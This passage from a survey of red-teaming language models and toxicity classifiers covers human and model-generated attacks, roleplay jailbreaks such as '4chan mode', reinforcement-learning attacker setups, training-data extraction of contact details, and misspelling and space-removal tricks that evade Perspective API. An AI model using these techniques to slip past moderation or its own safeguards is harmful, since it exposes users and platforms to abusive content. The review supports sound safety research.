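RealToxicityPrompts is still a common test for detoxification methods, often on small or old models. *UniDetox* (2025) uses it on GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon and Llama 2. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) tests GPT-2, GPT-J and Mistral-7B on the hardest prompts. It describes these prompts as designed to elicit toxic text, although Gehman and colleagues found them among ordinary web sentences.

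Newer tests address some of its limits. PolygloToxicityPrompts, from 2024, has 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. According to *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), the PolygloToxicityPrompts study found that toxicity increased with model size within the same family. The study also relied on Perspective API, so the benchmark has the same measurement problem. *TriEval* (2026) instead uses a language model as the judge. This avoids dependence on Jigsaw, but a judge model can also be biased, and a commercial one can also change.

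Continuing a sentence is no longer the usual task for chat models. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, list 13 safety benchmarks published since 2023, most of which test how models respond to questions or instructions. They also ran 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts on five older chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Perspective API flagged more of the answers when they asked the models to summarize a toxic prompt instead of continuing it, though the increase was not statistically clear for Llama 2. A faithful summary of an abusive sentence may repeat the abuse, so some of the increase may come from the task rather than a failure of the model's safety training.

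Rewriting the prompts to fit subjects such as finance or chemical engineering instead reduced the number of answers that scored as toxic. Gugg and colleagues suggest that technical vocabulary keeps Perspective API from detecting toxicity. The models may also have written milder text about these subjects, and distinguishing between the two explanations would require human ratings of the answers.

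## Human red teams and the datasets they left, 2019 to 2022

Ordinary prompts show how a model typically behaves, but not how it responds to users who deliberately try to make it say something offensive. From 2019, researchers paid people to try this and used the results to measure how easily a system failed and to train safer ones.

### Offensive messages that get past a classifier

For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained BERT to classify messages as offensive or safe, using about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. They did this partly because attacks by users had led the developers of the chatbot Tay to shut it down. Crowdworkers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would label as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation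 with someone the worker had just met online.

Workers could score up to five points in a session, with two attempts at each point. After collecting 1,000 messages that had fooled the classifier, the researchers trained a new one on them and started another round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

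Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. Annotators compared 100 of these with 100 from the first adversarial round. Profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and none of the adversarial ones. The adversarial messages more often used negation (23% compared with 12%) or figurative language (19% compared with 11%). Understanding some of them required knowledge of the world, such as that many cultures disapprove of eating cats.

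The table shows three classifiers' F1 scores on each kind of message. Here P is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and R is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Plus ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Plus adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

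The original classifier scored zero because every offensive message in that test had already fooled it. Adversarial training data helped a great deal against adversarial messages, but ordinary data gave better results on the other two tests. Kaushik and colleagues later found a similar pattern in question answering. The adversarially trained classifier also raised more false alarms. Only 71% of the Wikipedia comments it flagged were offensive, compared with 85% for the original.

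All these classifiers read one message at a time. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" In a fourth round, workers therefore continued an existing conversation, and their average score rose to 2.89. The size of this rise is uncertain because, according to the paper's appendix, 76.8% of the messages in this round got past both classifiers, which would give an average of about 4.7 with two attempts per point. A new classifier that could read the earlier conversation had an F1 of 66.4 on these messages, compared with 59.0 for one that could not.

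### Provoking a chatbot into offensive replies

A chatbot can give an offensive reply to an inoffensive question, so a classifier trained only on what people write may miss some offensive replies. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each conversation had up to 14 messages, and the worker marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels.

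The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive. The bots wrote a third of these, so roughly a quarter of the bots' messages are offensive. The bots included Facebook's BlenderBot, and only some of them used safety filters.

Some workers received new instructions to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between bots and workers, these instructions roughly doubled the odds that workers would mark a reply as unsafe. They raised the odds that the independent raters would do so by only about 21%, which suggests that they also changed how workers judged their own attacks. Workers also improved with practice. The odds that the raters would consider a reply unsafe rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation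 and 4% with each further task.

Xu and colleagues used the data to train a classifier that filtered both sides of a conversation. When it flagged a message, the bot suggested a harmless new topic, such as paddleboarding. On held-out conversations from the new dataset, this classifier had an F1 of 80.8, compared with 61.5 for the best classifier trained without such data. A version trained on single messages from the conversations reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the attacks rather than the added context.

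The researchers compared whole systems by having each one write the next reply in 180 adversarial conversations and asking people whether the reply was safe. BlenderBot gave a safe reply 55% of the time and GPT-2 59.4%. BlenderBot with the new filter reached 94.4%. The researchers also tried building the filter's behaviour into the model by replacing offensive exchanges in its training data with a change of subject. This version needed no separate filter, but only 78.3% of its replies were safe.

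Using the same conversations for every system made the comparison fair, since the result did not depend on which workers attacked which bot. But the attackers wrote their messages before the new filter existed, so the 94.4% figure probably overstates how well the filter would withstand people who could adapt to it.

A bot can also be safe because it refuses to engage. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, an earlier version of the paper, that a model that always claims not to know how to respond would be inoffensive but dull. So they also asked people which of two bots they would prefer for a long conversation. In the 2021 results, adding the new filter to BlenderBot made no significant difference to people's choices.

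Google used a similar design for its dialogue model LaMDA. *LaMDA* (2022) instructed workers to try to provoke an unsafe reply at every turn for five to ten exchanges. If none had appeared after ten, workers ended the conversation. Such caps limit the time spent on each attempt but miss failures that take longer to provoke. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (2022) objected that using people to attack chatbots was costly and "inherently not scalable", and proposed generating natural-sounding attacks automatically.

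### Trying to remove every violent continuation

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the research group Redwood Research, examined whether adversarial training could make failures extremely rare. The concern was future systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless substitute, the researchers used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier had to block any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character.

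The first classifier learned from about 166,000 labelled examples, mostly harmless, drawn from fan fiction. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote story excerpts and continuations by hand. They could submit an example if they believed it described an injury but the classifier gave this a probability below 5%.
- OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased the successful examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
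- Contractors used an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the classifier's score.

The tool combined human judgement with the methods of earlier automatic attacks. It used the gradient to choose what to highlight and a language model to make suggestions, but a person decided whether the altered text still described an injury.

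The table shows how many minutes contractors needed, on average, to find one successful example. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took, with or without the tool. It made no measurable difference on ordinary text. In a test with 2,447 injurious examples, the original and final classifiers each missed two. With so few errors, the test could not have detected a modest improvement.

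Both classifiers achieved this low error rate by blocking any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, which meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless examples. This hardly affected quality, because the story model could write another sentence. People preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Quality might suffer more in a system that cannot easily try again.

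Four months later, Ziegler (2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the classifier was not robust and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. With the editing tool, a team member had needed only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to let it through.

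Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs of contractors' editing, which would make it better at resisting those attacks without making it better at detecting injuries. The contractors had also mostly submitted borderline cases, such as a remark that only hinted that someone had been killed the day before. Their instructions encouraged this, because contractors had to lower the classifier's score as far as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat the same simple tricks. Ziegler thought more frequent updates and a reward for blatant examples might have worked better, but Redwood had not tested either change.

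### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, ran a much larger exercise at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack an AI assistant. The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

- The plain language model received one example of a conversation, so that it would reply as an assistant.
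- The prompted model received 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- The rejection sampling model generated 16 replies with the prompted model and kept the two that a separate preference model rated least harmful.
- The RLHF model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Here, the preference model supplied the scores that the training tried to raise.

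Ganguli and colleagues trained the preference model on data from the attacks. At each turn, the assistant gave two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances to find a failure and produced a labelled pair for training. The researchers collected far more attacks on the largest prompted model because they needed the data for the preference model.

| Attacks by model type | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 52 billion |
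|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

Workers did not know which model they were attacking. Before each conversation, they wrote a short description of their plan. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end workers rated their success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). They considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

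The researchers also used the preference model to score every reply for harmlessness, and took the lowest score in each conversation as the score for the whole conversation. One bad reply therefore gives the conversation a low score, even if the assistant refuses everything else. For example, if the assistant's four replies scored 1.2, 0.3, −2.1 and 0.8, the conversation would score −2.1.

### What made the models harder to attack

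Harmlessness scores showed that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but showed no clear trend for the other three types. Rejection sampling protected models best overall, though the largest RLHF model scored about as well as the largest rejection sampling model. Ganguli and colleagues thought the rejection sampling models were often harmless because they were evasive. All the models still gave some harmful replies.

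The result for RLHF is weaker than it appears. A preference model provided both the training signal and the measure of success, so RLHF models should score well by design, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. Larger RLHF models were also trained with larger preference models, so the trend does not isolate the effect of the assistant's size. The workers' ratings did not depend on the preference model, and they showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

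The workers' ratings were not very reliable either. Three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, half on the largest prompted model and half on the largest RLHF model. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. They had let each worker decide what counted as "harmful", so some disagreement was to be expected.

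The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests on RealToxicityPrompts. They suggest that the dataset's fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person who can respond to the model's answers.

### What the workers tried and what they missed

Reviewers sorted the sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the requests were subtler. In the full dataset, the researchers also found a group of 916 attacks that asked for personal information. Some of the addresses the assistant gave in reply were invented.

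About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. To save time, some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter, and swapped in new groups and letters. Ganguli and colleagues found that their main results held when they controlled for workers' skill, but this could not make up for kinds of attack that few or no workers had tried. The workers were also unlike the general population. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and nearly two-thirds had a degree.

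Nobody in Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming study asked the models to write malicious code, although the training data included Python programs. Workers did ask for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, but the researchers did not know whether the workers had the expertise to judge the answers. A worker without that expertise could rate an attack as successful because the answer sounded dangerous, even if the instructions would not work. The researchers suggested bringing in outside organisations with specialist knowledge.

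Anthropic's own staff also found a weakness that does not appear in the dataset. They could get the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malicious character or to enter "4chan mode", named after an online forum known for abuse. The researchers called these "roleplay attacks" and said they exploited the model's helpfulness. They are an early example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Thousands of paid attacks did not reveal this weakness, which suggests that the number of attacks is a poor guide to how thoroughly a team has tested a model.

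### One rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind addressed the lack of a definition by giving each attacker a specific rule. They were testing Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter assistant that answered questions and could support its answers with Google Search results. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice".

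In each conversation, a participant tried to make Sparrow break one rule and then judged whether it had. Glaese and colleagues used these judgments to train a model to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. They used its estimates in reinforcement learning, together with people's preferences between replies. After training, they also used the estimates to choose the best of eight possible replies.

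The best version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations, less often than versions that had only received a prompt or ordinary training on good examples. This figure is not comparable with the 35% success rate that Anthropic's workers reported, because Sparrow's attackers had to make it break a particular rule, while Anthropic's could aim for anything they considered harmful. DeepMind's 8% also excludes cases where the participant was unsure. Both figures rely on the attackers' own judgement.

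The average hides large differences between rules. The training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues offered several explanations:

- Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support medical claims or stereotypes.
- Many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke one.
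- The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect participants from distressing material.

The last explanation suggests that protecting workers can conflict with testing a model thoroughly. DeepMind allowed participants to skip rules that upset them, and Anthropic told its workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Both policies are reasonable, but they can leave the least data on the subjects that people find hardest to read about. However, when Anthropic surveyed the reviewers who read other people's attacks, they reported little distress, giving "upset" an average rating of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

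Glaese and colleagues also tested the effect of training on the attacks, some written by people and others generated by a language model. When they trained the model only to give replies that people preferred, it broke more rules. Adding attack conversations to the training reduced the rule-breaking, as did rewarding the model for following the rules, and doing both worked best.

### Publishing and reusing the attacks

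Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. They published the dataset partly because few other researchers could afford to collect one like it. Others could use it to train safety classifiers or study which attacks succeed, but also to train a deliberately harmful model. This was a practical concern because, by June 2022, an independent researcher had already trained a model called GPT-4chan on abusive forum posts. GPT-4chan also showed that such data was available elsewhere.

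Ganguli and colleagues also argued that companies have strong reasons to keep their red-teaming results private, because the conversations can be embarrassing or reveal weaknesses in a product. They had made most of their own decisions without outside agreement on who should attack a model, how to protect those people, or what counts as success. They called for a neutral forum where organisations could develop common standards.

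Researchers were still using some of the early datasets in 2025. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a dialogue research competition whose data included Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and about 6,000 offensive messages that people had written to get past a classifier. The size and design of the second set match those of Dinan and colleagues' collection. Researchers can still use the labels to test whether a newer classifier recognises an offensive message in context. The labels are much less useful for predicting how a current chatbot would respond to an attack, because the workers had adapted their messages to the replies of bots with at most a few billion parameters.

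## Attacks written by another language model

Paid workers can write only so many attacks, and all of them may overlook the same weakness. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model to write the attacks instead. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and the paper appeared in February 2022. Their design has three parts:

- The attacker is a language model that writes questions.
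- The target is the chatbot under test, which answers them.
- A classifier reads each question with its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful.

The target was Gopher, a base language model with 280 billion parameters. A hand-written prompt made it reply as a chatbot, but DeepMind had not trained it to refuse requests. Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations.

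### Four ways to generate questions

Perez and colleagues compared four ways of getting Gopher to write questions that would draw offensive replies:

- **Zero-shot prompting.** Gopher continued the text "List of questions to ask someone: 1." The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way.
- **Weighted few-shot sampling.** They added five of these questions to the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies.
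- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the fine-tuned model further, with a reward that was higher the more offensive the classifier rated the reply.

In few-shot sampling, the chance of picking a question as an example was proportional to e^(r/T), where r was the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times (e⁸) as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1.

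The reward in reinforcement learning was −log(1 − r), which is 0.69 when r is 0.5, 2.30 when r is 0.9 and 4.61 when r is 0.99. With this reward alone, the attacker could end up writing a single successful question over and over. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the fine-tuned model. Since that model writes natural questions, the penalty also discourages gibberish. The attacker's training minimised

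(1 − α) × reinforcement learning loss + α × KL penalty

With a smaller α, the attacker can move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward.

### The trade between difficulty and diversity

A useful set of test questions makes the target fail often and in many different ways. Perez and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU. This metric uses BLEU, a score for overlapping wording, to compare each question with 1,000 others from the same method, and keeps the highest score. "If you were invisible, what would you do?" scores high if the set also contains "If you could become invisible what would you do?" A lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording.

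The table gives the results for each method, with the opening questions that people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue in the last row.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
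| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The zero-shot rate of 3.7% amounts to 18,444 offensive replies. Reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty raised the rate to 42.3%, but 78% of the questions it produced contained the word "invisible", so the higher rate mostly reflects how well one kind of question works. Fixing the chatbot's answers about invisibility might remove most of these failures and leave many other kinds in place.

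Zero-shot questions are better for finding many kinds of failure, while reinforcement learning better imitates an attacker who repeats whatever works. Self-BLEU captures only part of this difference because it compares wording. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, 13.4% of replies were offensive when the few-shot examples were weighted much more heavily towards past successes, compared with 4.3% for zero-shot prompting. Self-BLEU hardly changed (33.7 compared with 32.5), but offensive questions rose from 4.8% to 36.1% of the total.

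### How the questions compare with human ones

People relied much more on offensive questions than Gopher did. Only about a quarter of the offensive replies to people's questions followed an inoffensive question, compared with about 84% of those to Gopher's zero-shot questions. The zero-shot results therefore better show what could happen to a user who isn't trying to provoke the chatbot.

The comparison probably understates what people can do. The workers had written their questions for other chatbots, whereas the attacking model had learned from Gopher's own replies through reinforcement learning. The test also used only the workers' opening questions, although the workers could build up an attack over a whole conversation.

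The two approaches exposed partly different failures. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 of which did not appear in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. One phrase, "this joke", led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text. Developers could remove such a joke before training the next model.

### Why the attacks had to be readable

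Earlier searches had produced universal triggers that read like gibberish. Perez and colleagues rejected such inputs because they wanted to find failures that users might encounter. They also argued that an apparently random string or character change reveals little about why a model fails. When they grouped the successful zero-shot questions by wording, one group was about what the chatbot would do if it faced no consequences. Gopher tended to answer as though the premise were true, so one possible fix was to add examples of refusals to its prompt or training data.

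Readable questions also let the researchers target a particular harm by rewriting one line of the prompt. However, testing only with natural language gives little evidence of how a model would respond to nonsense text, which later attacks on chat models used.

### Leaked training text and contact details

Perez and colleagues also checked the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions for text copied from Gopher's training data. They counted a reply as copying if it shared 13 consecutive words with the training data, and found 1,709 such replies, or about 0.3%. In 821 of them, the copied words occurred only once in the training data. Many people would not object to some of this copying, such as lines from an Emily Dickinson poem, but in another reply the chatbot presented a blogger's favourite books as its own favourites.

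Someone without access to a model's training data can still recover text from it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2 and ranked them by several measures, such as how well GPT-2 predicted a text compared with a smaller model or a file-compression program. Of the 1,800 candidates they examined, 604 contained memorised text, including some people's names and contact details. With the best method, 67% of the selected candidates were memorised. A 2023 follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reports extraction rates orders of magnitude higher on open models.

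Perez and colleagues changed the prompt to generate questions about a person's phone number, email address, home address or US Social Security number. They generated 100,000 questions of each kind.

| Detail | Replies containing one | Different numbers or addresses | Of these, found in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email address | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
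| Social Security number | 1,006 | 825 | 32 |

Most of these details did not occur in the training data, so Gopher probably made them up. Real details can cause harm even when they are public. About 200 of the phone numbers belonged to helplines, and the chatbot sometimes gave a suicide hotline's number in the wrong context or a hospital's number as its own. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 appeared to be fake, such as 123-45-6789, but one may have been real. The only home address in the replies appeared to be invented.

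### Groups of people and whole conversations

Researchers who test for bias usually choose the groups in advance and may leave some out. Perez and colleagues had Gopher generate 10,000 names of groups and 100,000 question templates, many of them hostile. They compared how often the chatbot's replies about each group were offensive. White men were among the groups that received offensive replies most often, while Jains and Sufi Muslims were among those that received them least often.

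This is nearly the reverse of what Sheng and colleagues had found with GPT-2, but the two studies used different models, questions and measures. Perez and colleagues suspected that the prompt that turned Gopher into a chatbot made it favour minority groups. They also recommended that people review any apparent bias, because some of the generated groups, such as "Gnomes" and "people who like brunch", were of little use.

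In the last test, the attacker and the chatbot took turns for up to eight messages each. The researchers sampled 4,000 conversations for each of several prompting methods. The share of offensive replies tended to rise over a conversation when the attacker was trying to provoke the chatbot. A reply was also more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been. Perez and colleagues concluded that developers should end offensive conversations early. The subject of the conversation may also explain part of the pattern, because a provocative subject is likely to lead to more offensive replies throughout.

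### Errors made by the classifier

All the counts of offensive replies depend on the classifier, which agreed with human labels on 84.5% of messages in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. When real failures are rare, many of the flagged replies may be false alarms, as with toxicity scores. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended having people or other classifiers check the flagged replies when a classifier is unreliable.

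Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody reads the replies that the classifier passes. A hate speech classifier, for instance, will not detect misinformation. A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kinds of questions in the test and the kinds of harm the classifier can recognise.

Perez and colleagues found an error in their own classifier. In the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, people always sent the first message, so odd-numbered messages were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as even-numbered ones. The classifier learned this pattern and rated opening questions as offensive too often. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second message, the share of the attacker's questions rated offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

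Reinforcement learning makes such errors more serious because an attacker can earn reward by finding replies that the classifier misjudges. This study used the same classifier to supply the reward and to measure the success rate.

### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* why the attacker settles on one pattern. Training makes the attacker more likely to repeat the few successful questions it has found, and the reward does not favour untried ones. A stronger KL penalty keeps the questions varied but also keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at finding failures.

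Hong and colleagues added rewards for randomness and for questions that differed in wording and meaning from all the attacker's earlier ones. Against GPT-2 and two instruction-following models, this produced more varied questions without reducing the share of replies classified as toxic. The method also found 196 prompts to which a Llama 2 chat model gave replies classified as toxic. However, the four examples in the paper's main text are odd rather than abusive. In one, the model claims that college football "is not a real or possible activity", which the classifier gave a 51% probability of being toxic.

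According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), rewards based on past questions also become less effective at encouraging variety as training continues. *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* (Raheja, Pochhi and Curie, 2024) describes an alternative, GFlowNet fine-tuning, which aims to make an attack's probability proportional to its reward so that several good attacks can remain likely. *DiveR-CT* criticizes this method for not encouraging the attacker to look for new kinds of attack.

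*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separated choosing a goal from writing the attack. A language model produced varied goals, such as getting instructions for hijacking a car, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts that differed from its previous ones.

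The attacker's total reward was its reward for success multiplied by its reward for novelty, so repeating a successful attack earned little. In an invented example, an attack with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty would earn 0.09, while one with 0.6 and 0.5 would earn 0.30. One version also removed the part of each embedding that represented the goal, so the novelty reward depended on the attacker's tactics.

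The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo. An attack succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply, and a higher diversity score means the attacks' embeddings were less alike.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Novelty reward from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 |
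| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 |

The last method has the best balance in the table, but only 3% of its attacks achieved their assigned goal, compared with 15% for the one-attempt version. Beutel and colleagues also warned that an attacker may succeed by exploiting the classifier's weaknesses instead of the target's.

Adding a reward for variety can make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a reward made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar kinds of tasks in one set-up, but made training collapse in another with a different target and judge.

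Perez and colleagues had suggested training the attacker and the target together, so that the target would learn from each new attack. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, did this in three runs with open models, rewarding the attacker only for success. By the end, the attacks on each harmful request were 61% to 63% as spread out as at the start, measured by the distances between their embeddings. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original target rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

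Some of the lost variety may reflect longer attacks, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the spread was 68% to 72% of the original. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava compared a fixed target with one that kept learning. After 12 iterations, the attacker kept about 50% of its original spread against the fixed target and 89% against the learning one. Updating the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so an attacker rewarded only for success kept returning to similar attacks.

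## Attacks on deployed systems before ChatGPT

DeepMind's researchers attacked a chatbot they had set up themselves, which the public could not use. Before ChatGPT, people also attacked services open to anyone, such as comment filters, translators and Twitter chatbots. Some were researchers, who tested which attacks would work and recorded how often each one did. Others were pranksters, activists and criminals. Their attacks show what people did outside research, and most accounts of them come from companies and journalists.

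### Repeated tests of Perspective API

Perspective API became an early target because Google and Jigsaw launched it with a demonstration website where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked it with access only to these scores. They took nine insulting phrases from the site's examples, which scored between 79% and 91%, and misspelled the insulting words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The scores fell to between 2% and 20%.

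The test used nine phrases edited by hand, so it showed that evasion was possible but not how often it would succeed. Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that an edit that disguised a word in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a list of edits and reuse them. One defence they suggested was to block users temporarily after several rejected comments, but this would not stop an attacker who tested edits on the demonstration site and posted only the version that worked.

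Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, retested the same nine phrases on Perspective, with the same edits. They also tried a new attack that removed the spaces between words and added one friendly word. The table gives the average score for the nine phrases on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the phrases | February 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.94 |
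| With the 2017 edits | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| With the new attack | – | 0.34 |

Google had evidently updated the model. Only one of the phrases with the old edits still scored below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment "unlikely to be considered toxic". The new attack brought all nine phrases below that threshold.

Gröndahl and colleagues also ran the new attack on seven hate-speech detectors from published research. The five word-based detectors failed almost completely, with F1 scores of 0.01 or less, because removing the spaces turns a sentence into a single unknown word. The F1 scores of the two character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The detectors were unreliable even without an attack. When the researchers tested six of them on datasets other than their training data, F1 never exceeded 0.51.

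An attacker can also prepare edits without sending the target service any queries. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained their own toxicity classifier on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's parent company had released. They attacked it with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose which letters to change, and trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices. This network altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer rated them toxic, changing an average of five letters per comment. They submitted the comments to Perspective only after making these edits.

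The average score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the label "toxic". The 42% is a generous measure of the attack's success because it includes comments that Perspective moved only to "uncertain", the band between 0.3 and 0.7. In a separate check, a similar version of the attack had little effect on human judgments: annotators called 87.6% of the altered comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

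Neither Hosseini's paper nor Gil's mentions a reply from Google. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), Google acknowledged after the first attack that machine learning was not enough, and advised in its code repository against using the software for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The New York Times had planned to use the software to flag comments for human moderators, which was consistent with that advice.

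Later assessments of Perspective conflict. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) attributes a great improvement over the service's first three years to public criticism, whereas *Not-in-Perspective* found no significant improvement since 2017. The two papers may concern different faults. Gröndahl's repeat test is good evidence that misspellings had become less effective. *Not-in-Perspective* concentrates on negation, which Hosseini and colleagues had also tried in 2017, when adding "not" to "It's stupid and wrong" lowered its score only from 89% to 83%. After another update to the model, *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxic language.

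### Commercial sentiment and moderation services

*TextBugger* was the widest test of commercial classifiers, attacking ten sentiment services or models and five toxicity detectors in 2018. Like TextFooler, it uses the classifier's scores to find the most important words and choose their replacements, but it tries small misspellings as well as near-synonyms.

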